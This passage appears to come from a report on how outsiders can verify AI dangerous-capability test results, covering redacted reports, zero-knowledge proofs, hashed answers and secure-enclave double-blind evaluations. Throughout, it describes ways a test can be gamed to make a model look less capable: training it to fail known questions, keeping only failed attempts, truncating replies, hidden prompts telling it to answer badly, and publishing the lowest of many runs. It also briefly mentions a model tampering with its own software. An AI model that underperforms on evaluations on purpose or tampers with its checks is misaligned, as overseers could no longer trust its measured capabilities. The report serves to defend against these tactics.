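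STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, is closer to the subject because it deals with chemical and biological tests. Its criteria cover whether a report explains how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people perform on the same tasks, and how the results led to the conclusion. The Mythos 5.1 card does well on human comparisons. Experts averaged 0.221 on the virology questions, compared with the model's 0.58, and 57 people have attempted an RNA design challenge. The step from results to conclusion is harder to check because it depends on Anthropic's view of the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement.

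Other developers publish less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned tests without giving the results, and he found several similar omissions in Anthropic's much longer card. In a later review, *GPT 5.5*, he doubted that the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) would have revealed a new dangerous capability. OpenAI mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but readers can't tell from that number what the partners found or whether any of them looked for danger. Zvi suggested that every company should run all the tests that any of them runs, which would at least make the results comparable. These are one reader's assessments, not a systematic survey.

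*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in laws that require companies to disclose information about their training data. The same fallacies can affect capability reports.

The *specification gap* is a mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires. A company might state that its training data include copyrighted books, but an author who wants to know whether her own book is among them needs some way to search the data. California's annual incident report will have a similar gap if people expect it to show what current models can do.

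An *enforcement gap* arises when a law requires a disclosure but nobody can verify its accuracy. Shen and colleagues consider it extremely hard to verify even a basic description of training data by querying the finished model. An investigation may have to start with a complaint from a worker or supplier who knows the description is false. Confirming that a company used the data it disclosed is also easier than finding data it left out, much as the IAEA found it easier to check Iraq's declared material than to discover undeclared sites.

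Finally, accurate information may change neither what developers do nor what the public understands. Shen and colleagues call this the *impact gap*. A risk report could satisfy every disclosure rule and still have no effect if no one with authority reads it.

The paper analyses policies and does not measure how often capability reports are wrong. None of these studies compares a large sample of published safety findings with the full records behind them. Without that comparison, a long report is only weak evidence that a company has left out nothing important.

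### What a redacted report should keep

Some redaction is clearly justified. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site by members of an international network of AI institutes, favours openness by default. But it recommends that evaluators withhold hazardous questions and answers, descriptions of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards, and a large share of any test set that later models might otherwise train on.

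ISED would give different readers different versions. A developer might receive details of every vulnerability, and a government body might receive sensitive material under controls. The public would get enough to understand the result. When the questions must stay secret, evaluators can explain how they wrote and validated them, and perhaps give invented examples.

These reasons seldom justify removing an entire result. The name of a pathogen or the steps of a protocol could help an attacker, but the number of attempts and the version of the model usually could not. A breakdown by task is a harder case, because it might show an attacker where the model is most useful. In the example with 12 harmful steps, the developer could publish how many steps the model completes reliably and tell only a regulator which ones.

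ISED's minimum for an evaluation report covers its purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. Adding what readers would need to avoid the problems above, a useful redacted report on a dangerous-capability test should state at least:

- what danger the test concerns, and what result the developer decided in advance would count as dangerous
- which version of the model the testers used, whether it could refuse, and what tools and computing budget it had
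- the number of tasks and attempts, with results detailed enough to reveal a completed harmful sequence
- the statistical uncertainty, and how well people perform on the same tasks
- any other relevant tests that the developer ran but did not report
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could edit the account
- what kind of material is missing, why, and who has seen the full version

Developers can easily report a score's uncertainty, and doing so can change how the score is interpreted. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If a developer's danger threshold were 85%, a report that gave only the 83% would make the model look clearly below the threshold, even though the interval extends above it.

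A developer could still invent any of these details or get them wrong by mistake. Shen and colleagues see two ways to close the gap between what laws require and what would achieve the laws' goals. Lawmakers could demand fuller disclosure, or researchers could develop technical methods for verifying a statement while revealing less.

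## Can a cryptographic proof show that a reported score is true?

For some models and tests, a developer can already use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a score without handing over the model. The proof is like the neutron test for warheads, but it is carried out on digital data. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, using small models that ranged from simple regressions to a miniature language model.

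### A proven evaluation, step by step

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to prove that its model completed 24 of 200 tasks.

1. **Commit to the weights.** The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. **Commit to the test.** The parties fix the 200 tasks and the marking rule, and publish either the tasks or a fingerprint of them.
3. **Translate the model.** Software turns the model into a *circuit*, a long list of arithmetic steps with an equation that each step must satisfy. It also produces a large key for making proofs and a small key for checking them.
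4. **Run the model.** The developer runs the 200 tasks in the ordinary way and records the inputs and outputs. The proofs can come later, a strategy that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".
5. **Prove the outputs.** For each task, the developer generates a proof that a model with the published fingerprint turns this input into this output.
6. **Prove the score.** A further proof covers the marking. It shows that all 200 proofs are valid, that they share one fingerprint, and that 24 answers are correct.
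7. **Verify.** Anyone with the small key can check the result without the weights.

The verifier can detect an error in the computation without repeating it. In a simplified version of the proof, the developer encodes its record of the computation as a polynomial that equals zero everywhere if every step is correct. If any step is wrong, the polynomial equals zero at no more than *d* points, where *d* is its degree. The verifier picks a point at random from an enormous set and checks whether the polynomial equals zero there. With a degree of 1,000 and 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false record passes with a probability of at most 1,000/2¹²⁴, or about 1 in 2 × 10³⁴. To avoid a live exchange, the software can compute the point from a fingerprint of the developer's messages instead of picking it at random, and the developer can't control the result.

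A proof's *soundness error* is the chance that a verifier accepts a false statement. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for language models with a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹. This figure includes the effect of a computing puzzle that makes each attempt to cheat require more computation. A mistake in the software is much more likely.

Unlike a random sample of transcripts, a proof of all 200 answers catches one false answer as reliably as 76.

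### What remains visible

A proof can hide the weights and still reveal other information. South and colleagues' system lets a reader tell what general kind of model the developer used, such as a transformer, the design behind most language models. More seriously, the simplest way to publish the 200 proofs is to bundle them with the model's answers. Those answers may be the most dangerous part of the record in a biological-weapons test, and a competitor could train a copycat model on them.

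South and colleagues propose an alternative, a custom proof that discloses only the score and not the answers. Readers can then no longer mark the answers themselves, so somebody has to check the marking code. Hiding the answers also brings back the problem with averages, because nobody can see whether the 24 completed tasks include a whole harmful process. The developer could address this by proving a different statement, such as that the model completed no more than three of the 12 harmful steps. The parties would have to agree on that statement before they know the results.

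The developer still sees the test questions, because it has to run the model on them. An outside evaluator can keep the questions secret until the developer has committed to its weights, but they will no longer be secret when the developer tests its next model. South and colleagues also consider tests that stay hidden from the public. Readers can learn nothing from a single score on an unknown test, but scores are more useful if the developer proves them for two models on the same hidden test.

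### What a proven 12% would establish

South and colleagues give the example of researchers who claim that their private model performs well. Proving that a model with the stated score exists is useful in that case, because a high score is hard to get by accident. A dangerous-capability report usually claims that a model performs poorly, and anyone can build a model that does. A proof that *some* committed model scored 12% therefore establishes very little until the fingerprint is tied to the model that people are worried about.

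The developer can link them by also proving which model produced some of its public service's answers. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge an answer, which the provider must then prove came from a model with the published fingerprint. Each challenge covers only one answer. If the service secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 100 random challenges would have about a 63% chance of catching it. If the developer uses a model only internally, outsiders have no answers to challenge.

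Testers also prefer a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. Its fingerprint won't match the public version's, and fingerprints can't show how similar two files are. If the fingerprints do match, the developer may have tested the version that refuses harmful requests.

A developer could also get a valid proof of a misleadingly low score by selecting the model's failures. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model solves each task 60% of the time, which would put it above the 50% danger threshold. If the developer ran every task four times and kept a failure whenever there was one, the model would appear to score 0.6⁴, or about 13%, and every proof would still be valid. Solberg's system can prevent this because it computes the random choices from a number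 that the client supplies.

A developer could also make a model fail a test by cutting its answer short. Solberg's proofs cover the rule for when the model stops, but he reports that FlashProve, a system Anthropic published in November 2026, accepts a truncated reply as a genuine shorter one. A customer who pays for a full answer might notice the truncation, but in a dangerous-capability test the developer benefits if the model stops before it reaches the solution.

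The proof also doesn't check the quality of the test or the elicitation. If the tasks have little to do with real attacks, or the prompts bring out only half of what the model can do, the developer can still prove the 12% score. If the prompts are hidden too, the developer could use them to tell the model to answer badly. Verifiers can prevent such instructions by insisting on prompts they have seen.

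### What a proof costs

South and colleagues' method took too much time and memory to be practical for large models. For a miniature language model with 250,000 parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), one proof took about 46 minutes to make, and the method needs a separate proof for each token the model produces. The key for making the proofs took up 219 gigabytes, although checking a proof took under three seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that the toolkit South and colleagues used ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine with a model smaller than GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

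Proving times have since fallen quickly. *zkGPT*, a 2025 paper by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved GPT-2's output in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Solberg. The table also includes two systems from November 2026. The FlashProve figures are from Solberg's comparison, except the time per passage, which follows from his reported rate of 111 tokens per second.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
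|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24, on one H100 GPU | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | No |

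By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. Solberg's proof covers a whole reply. At FlashProve's rate, a developer could prove 200 multiple-choice answers in about half an hour on one GPU. If each of the 200 tasks took 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer, Solberg's system would take about five hours and cost about $13, at his estimate of 6.4 cents per proof.

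These sums are tiny compared with the cost of an expert study, so price is no longer a good reason to refuse to provide proofs for short answers. Price is still a reason not to prove everything a public service does, since Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

Proofs from Solberg's system also leak a little information about the weights, and he calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. He therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. All the models in the table are public, and none of these results shows what resources a proof would require for a leading company's unreleased model. Even so, FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, says that proving which version of a model is running appears achievable with current methods.

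The model in the proof can also differ from the one the company runs. Companies run their models with rounded decimal arithmetic, and the last digits can change with the software or with how many requests the computer handles at once. A proof needs exact answers, so Solberg and Anthropic both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A similar difference wouldn't matter if a model scored 12% against a threshold of 50%, but it could if the score were 49%.

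### Checking random parts of the computation

A verifier who accepts a weaker guarantee can use a much faster method. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights and to every intermediate number the model computed in producing its answer. The verifier then picks one of the final numbers at random. The developer opens that number, the numbers that fed into it, and the weights that connect them, and the verifier repeats this one small calculation. The verifier then picks one of those inputs at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the original question.

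The path has to run all the way back through the computation because isolated checks miss too much. When Anchuri and colleagues compared models, the differences usually appeared only in the late stages, so a random check near the beginning would probably pass.

According to Anchuri and colleagues, the developer can produce such a proof in milliseconds, though it is moderately larger than a full proof. They say a full proof with zkLLM, an older system, takes around 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

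The method is fast, but it gives the verifier good evidence only against a developer who secretly runs a substantially different model. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and the method caught the substitute every time. Their attempts to forge records that would pass also failed across millions of paths. But a developer could instead run the right model and alter a single number. Checking one path would then catch the change with a probability of at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of values in the widest layer of the network. If *N* is 10,000, a verifier would need to check about 30,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. The method also reveals the weights along each path, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

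*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design by an independent researcher, combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs and works on the model as companies run it, rather than on a version converted to whole numbers. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch companies that save money by serving a cheaper model, and they may be adequate for that. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

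Neither method suits a dangerous-capability test very well, because random checks are worst at finding small changes. A developer that wants a low score may need to spoil only one token in each correct answer, while a company that cheats to save computing power has to cheat on a large part of the work.

### Tests with hashed answers

A much simpler scheme, called a *hashmark*, protects the answers to a test instead of the model. Experts write questions about a dangerous subject and publish them with a fingerprint, or *hash*, of each correct answer. A developer hashes its model's answers and counts the matches, much as a website checks a password without storing it. Someone who doesn't know an answer can't read it from the hash. An organiser can remove bad questions by having several experts answer each one and keeping only the questions for which their hashes match.

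The scheme works only for questions with one short, exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. The answer must also be hard to guess, because anyone can crack a yes-or-no question by hashing both words. Organisers can use a deliberately slow hash, but if each guess takes a minute, one processor core can still try 10,000 chemical names in about a week, and 1,000 cores can do it in ten minutes.

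AI models make guessing easier. A model that finds the right answer once in 100 attempts would do badly on the test, but an attacker could hash all 100 attempts and see which one matches. The published questions may also draw attention to dangerous subjects. Harmless decoy questions would waste attackers' effort, but they would also make the score harder to interpret. If 10% of the questions were dangerous, a model could know every dangerous answer and still score only 10%.

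A hashmark lets a developer measure its model, but an outsider can't verify the reported score, because a dishonest developer can report fewer matches than it found. A zero-knowledge proof could make the score verifiable by showing that the committed model's answers, once hashed, match exactly 24 of the 200 published hashes.

### Tools, laboratories and human graders

The most informative danger tests are often long tasks in which a model uses tools. Their results are much harder to prove than answers to fixed questions, partly because they involve much more text. McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 10 million tokens. At Solberg's rate for 4,096-token passages, proving that much text would take one GPU about 2.6 days per task, or nearly a year and a half for 200 tasks. The true time would be longer because each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so this part of the work grows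 with the square of the text's length.

A model's use of tools is a separate problem. If a model writes a program and runs it, the developer has to prove both that the model wrote the program and that the computer ran it correctly. South and colleagues point out that this is manageable if the developer publishes the code, because anyone can then run it again. If the code must stay private, the proof has to cover the execution as well as every token in the right order. No one can recompute a website's reply if the site has since changed. Song's design does not cover whether information from outside tools is true.

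Some results come from a person or a laboratory, and no circuit can reproduce them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* treats any such source as an *oracle*, which answers questions without showing how. It proves that no method can verify every computation that relies on an oracle while keeping the data secret. This holds even if the verifier has much more time than the original computation took, and even if secrecy only requires that the verifier can't recover all of the secret data.

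The proof uses an imaginary table of test results, with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each laboratory test. A zero means that the molecule passed. If there are 20 tests and about a million molecules, and each result is decided by a coin toss, there is a 37% chance that no molecule passes every test. A cheating developer can pick a molecule at random, pretend that its row is all zeros, and send exactly the messages that an honest developer would send if it were. The verifier can detect this only by asking the laboratory about that row, which requires knowing the molecule.

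The same argument rules out a general solution through debate. If both AI systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, its opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the verifier above.

The result assumes random answers and applies to methods that must work for *every* such computation, so particular tests may still allow a private proof. There is also a general workaround in which the oracle digitally signs each answer, so the verifier doesn't have to ask the question again. The paper proves that any computation of this kind can then be verified in zero knowledge, provided that a standard kind of cryptographic fingerprint is secure and the signer is trustworthy.

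In the running example, an expert could read the 200 answers and sign a grade for each. The developer would then prove that it holds 200 signed grades, that they belong to answers from the committed model, and that 24 are passes. The public would see neither the answers nor the individual grades, but the expert would see all the answers. A signature also doesn't show that a grade is right. If the expert marked too strictly, the model's score would be too low, but the proof would still be valid.

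## Can an outsider test a model without seeing its weights?

Evaluators who test a model through the developer's online service have to trust the developer with their questions, and even a zero-knowledge proof requires the developer to see them. In a *double-blind evaluation*, the two parties send the model and the test to a sealed computer that neither can see inside. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first such evaluation to protect both a company's proprietary model and another organisation's unpublished test.

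### Secure enclaves and attestation

A *secure enclave* is a computing environment isolated by hardware so that even the machine's operator can't see what is inside. On an ordinary rented computer, the cloud company could read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer requested and return false results. Enclaves are meant to prevent both.

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so an operator who copied the memory couldn't read it.

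An *attestation* is a signed statement by the hardware about which software and data it is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next layer before passing control to it, and the chip signs the full list. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The user also sends a random number that the chip must include in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The attestation also contains a new public key, and only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with it.

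A fingerprint is useful only if the user knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer above the chip's own firmware to have public source code that always compiles to the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and calculate the fingerprint it should have. If somebody has substituted a different version, one honest person can expose the change by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

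Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A correctly identified program could still copy a user's data to another computer, or let an administrator log in and change it after the check. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems without remote login, and programs that can send out little or no data.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the developer in the running example agrees to let an outside evaluator test its model on 200 secret tasks. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has seven steps:

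1. **Start the enclave.** One party rents it from a cloud company. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. **Check the software.** Each party requests an attestation and compares the fingerprints.
3. **Practise on a mock-up.** The developer can supply a fake model that accepts the same commands as the real one, so that the evaluator can write code that will work with it. The evaluator can supply fake tasks.
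4. **Send the secrets.** The developer encrypts the weights and the code that runs the model, and sends them to the enclave. The evaluator does the same with the tasks and the marking code.
5. **Approve the code.** Each party reviews the other's code with the secret passages blacked out. Software in the enclave confirms that those passages use only operations from an agreed list.
6. **Run the test.** The enclave starts only when both parties have approved.
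7. **Release the result.** The enclave sends the agreed output to one or both parties and shuts down.

The fifth step deals with a problem that encryption can't solve. A passage of the developer's code that the evaluator can't read might send the tasks back to the developer. Trask and colleagues point out that any program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which are not trade secrets and can't transmit anything over a network. If the hidden passages can use only operations like these, the evaluator knows they can't leak the tasks, even without knowing how the developer has arranged the operations.

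### The trials of 2024 and 2025

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic used GPT-2 in place of one of its own models, and the institute used five questions from a public biology dataset in place of a confidential test. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

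The trial couldn't show whether either side would trust the enclave with a real secret, because neither had put one in it. The researcher who ran the test could also see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

The trial was more informative about the work involved. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 71 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the results, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Some participants asked for something as simple as a web browser's padlock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle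 than computing speed.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also gives evidence to the public. An enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave can attach an attestation to each reply showing that it came from the logged model. This would help with the identity claim if the developer runs its whole service in enclaves.

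The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with its weights compressed to four bits each to fit into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. An attestation can prove that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two are equally capable. In a dangerous-capability test, a similar loss would make the original look safer than it is.

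The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens per second compared with the graphics chip's 202. If the running example's 200 tasks each required 4,096 tokens of output, the prototype would need about five days and the graphics chip about 68 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues say the prototype cost 21.7 times as much to run as the graphics chip, but their own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens put it at about 48 times. The lower figure matches a comparison with the same kind of processor without an enclave. They expected enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and later trials have achieved lower overhead than that.

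### The Gemini tests of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google announced double-blind evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two outside organisations tested the model. AVERI, an institute that researches AI auditing and employs Brundage, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

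The enclave ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. In the MLCommons test, AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff judged them. The attestation therefore didn't cover the judging, so anyone who relies on AVERI's results has to trust that its staff judged the responses well.

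The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of its AILuminate benchmark, which no model had ever processed. Their subjects included cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* has evaluators mark each response as "violating" or "non-violating", so a refusal gets a good mark whether or not the model knows how to make a chemical weapon. The result therefore can't support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also describes version 1.0 as simulating a naive or moderately knowledgeable user, not a specialist who knows how to draw out a model's abilities. MLCommons warns that a good result does not mean a model is safe.

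Trask and colleagues' technical report contains no scores from either test. It also gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, and a published fingerprint of the test would have settled which was correct. Google employees wrote the report with staff of the other organisations, so it isn't an independent assessment. It does show that a large developer was willing to put a proprietary model into such a system, which the 2024 trial could not show. The model was old, though. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes a newer model in the same line.

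In practice, the evaluators depended on Google more than the seven-step procedure was designed to require. An enclave protects its user as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. This is usually a reasonable assumption because a cloud company has little reason to spy on a test, but here Google owned the cloud and was also the developer being tested. Its services also signed and verified the attestations. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they couldn't rebuild it with the same fingerprint because each build includes private signing keys.

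Google also couldn't rewrite all the model's code using public operations, because that would have taken too much engineering work for a pilot. As a result, some of the code in the enclave was neither open to inspection nor limited to the agreed list. Trask and colleagues disclose this and say that AVERI accepted it. There is no sign that anything leaked, and Google would have had much to lose by stealing benchmark questions. Still, Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" depends partly on trust in Google.

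In the 2024 trial, Microsoft hosted the enclave, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations. Neither company was a party to the evaluation. An evaluator could ask for outside companies to fill these roles in a higher-stakes test, but the developer would then have to send its weights to another company's data centre.

### Why the test has to stay secret

Isaac and colleagues compare a model that has seen the test questions to a student who has peeked at an exam. The comparison fits ordinary benchmarks, on which developers want high scores. Trask and colleagues cite research on 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked benchmark questions.

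Leaked test questions can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. If questions and answers accidentally end up in the training data, the model may memorise them and score too high. A developer that knows the questions and wants a low score can train the model to fail them. Suppose the model in the running example could complete 120 of the 200 tasks. The developer could train it to fail 96 of those and report a score of 12%, while the model remained nearly as good at similar tasks that aren't on the test.

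An evaluator who has kept some tasks secret can detect this kind of training. Suppose the developer saw 100 of the tasks in an earlier round, and the model now completes 12% of those but 60% of 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 48 points. This works only if the new tasks are about as difficult as the old ones. The new tasks also stop being secret once they are run, unless the evaluator runs them somewhere the developer can't read them, such as an enclave.

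Keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from weakening the model on a whole subject, because a developer can train a model to fail at virology without knowing the exact questions. If the developer releases that weakened model, the training may have made it safer. If it releases a different model, the test result doesn't apply to the released one, and an enclave can't detect the switch unless the public service also provides attestations.

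A developer could also have several versions tested and publish only the most convenient score. Trask and colleagues cite a leading company that tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best one. In a danger test, the most convenient score would be the lowest. A model with a true success rate of 53% has about an 18% chance of scoring below 50% on 200 randomly chosen tasks. If the developer could repeat the test ten times, each with new tasks, the chance of at least one score below 50% would be about 86%. If every test had to go through a public log like the one in Attestable Audits, the log would reveal the other nine tests.

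### Measuring a model from the inside

Evaluators increasingly want to examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers, because the computations may reveal abilities that the model doesn't show when questioned. Developers resist because such access could expose more of their trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes putting the measuring tools into the enclave with the model and checking everything that comes out. According to the paper, existing enclaves are ready for this, but engineers still have to build and test the measuring layer.

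Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, tested a system of this kind in 2026 with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The trial used eight NVIDIA H200 chips and *vllm-lens*, a public tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tool copies a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers each layer computes. Pour Demain's design would also let an evaluator alter these numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes, or record which specialised parts of the model handle a question.

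McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave made the work 33–38% slower. They write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in the trial's success. Their text gives this range for GLM-5.1, but their table appears to give 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and the higher figure for an unnamed model. The table below shows the times for the unnamed model.

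| How the model runs | Without enclave | With enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fast mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Step by step, no measuring tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Step by step, with the measuring tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

In its fast mode, the graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions and rarely communicates with the main processor. The measuring tool can't copy activations during a replay, so it makes the main processor issue each instruction separately. The two chips then exchange many more messages, and an enclave adds a small delay to each one by encrypting it.

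The 38% is the difference between slow operation inside an enclave and slow operation outside one. If the runs are otherwise comparable, a measured run in an enclave is nearly five times slower than the normal fast mode, mostly because of the measuring tool. That is tolerable for an occasional audit. McCann-Sayles and Verma also think a better tool could leave most of the model in the fast mode and slow down only the layers it examines.

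The trial shows that evaluators can run these tools on a large model in an enclave. It is weaker evidence of whether developers will allow this, because the trial put no secret weights at risk. SGLang's *GLM-5.1* confirms that GLM-5.1's weights are public under an open licence.

### Keys, memory and leaks

Every attestation depends on the chip maker. If the secret numbers in a chip leak, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses for certificates, someone could sign false attestations that look genuine. The chip's lowest layer of software is closed, so users can't rebuild it and have to trust the maker, though they can refuse any version with known faults. Trask and colleagues add that this layer is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use it to target a particular evaluation.

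Physical attacks have defeated some enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that current designs usually offer only limited protection against a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the machine. This matters more for AI developers than for most enclave users, because many developers own the data centres they would ask outsiders to trust.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers. This protects the audit's result better than it protects the secrecy of the weights and the test. Suppose two makers' enclaves each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker who wants to forge a result must break both, which has a 0.25% chance. An attacker who wants to steal the weights and the test needs to break only one, because each enclave contains both, and the chance that at least one enclave is broken is nearly 10%.

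Memory is another limit. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The H100 in the Gemini tests holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. The Pour Demain trial shows that an enclave can now extend over eight chips, an option Schnabl and colleagues did not have in 2025. The largest models would need more than eight chips and encrypted connections between machines, which Trask and colleagues list as their next step. Speed on a single machine is becoming less of a problem. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of only a few percent on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips when they configured the system correctly.

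Even a perfect enclave has to release some output, and the evaluator could use it to take secrets out. A score out of 200 carries less than eight bits, but full answers to 200 tasks, at 4,096 tokens each and about 17 bits per token, could carry up to 1.7 megabytes. A dishonest evaluator would need over 400,000 such tests to copy all of GLM-5.1's weights, again at one byte per parameter, but a single test could carry a description of a model's architecture. If one layer produces 8,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, its activations for the same answers would fill about 13 gigabytes. To limit such leaks, Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

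A test can also leak information that isn't in its result. McCann-Sayles and Verma consider even the size of the weights file highly sensitive. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that when a model runs on many chips, the timing of messages between the chips could reveal how the model works.

Sealing the enclave more tightly reduces the number of tests the parties can run in it. An enclave that can send almost nothing out doesn't allow tests in which the model uses the internet, though the parties could put a simulated network inside. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with cybersecurity tests, because the machine would halt if a model tampered with its own software. This would require repeated checks during the test, because fingerprints taken as the software loads can't reveal a later change.

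### Tamper-evident and purpose-built hardware

One remedy for physical attacks is an enclosure that prevents tampering or at least records it. An inspector could then examine the machine after a test, as nuclear inspectors check container seals. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports on methods that would detect tampering from changes in the hardware's physical properties. Other speakers proposed open-source chip designs that outsiders could inspect for weaknesses, and cheaper ways to prove mathematically that a design lacks certain kinds of flaws.

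None of these would necessarily be enough against a government that controls the data centre. In that case, the workshop's summary recommends adding evidence from outside the machines, such as sensors that record power use. Such sensors are easier to accept because they reveal little about a model, but they also provide little evidence of what it can do.

A more ambitious idea is to design hardware for verification from the start. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would pair each AI chip with a second processor that monitors whether the chip's use follows agreed rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. Outsiders could inspect the second processor's design, and the parties could update the rules as their agreement changed. The second processor might confirm that a particular model took a particular test, or that a training run stayed below an agreed size.

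Purpose-built hardware would take years to reach most data centres, and a developer could meanwhile keep using its existing chips. Some researchers are therefore looking for methods that work with those chips. At the workshop, Baker, who wrote the study of nuclear verification, outlined one based on memory. A verifier would challenge a computer to prove what its memory contains, or that it has erased everything else. If agreed data fill nearly all of the memory, little room is left for a secret model. The verifier would still need to know about every computer that could hold one.

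## Does a low score show that a capability is absent?

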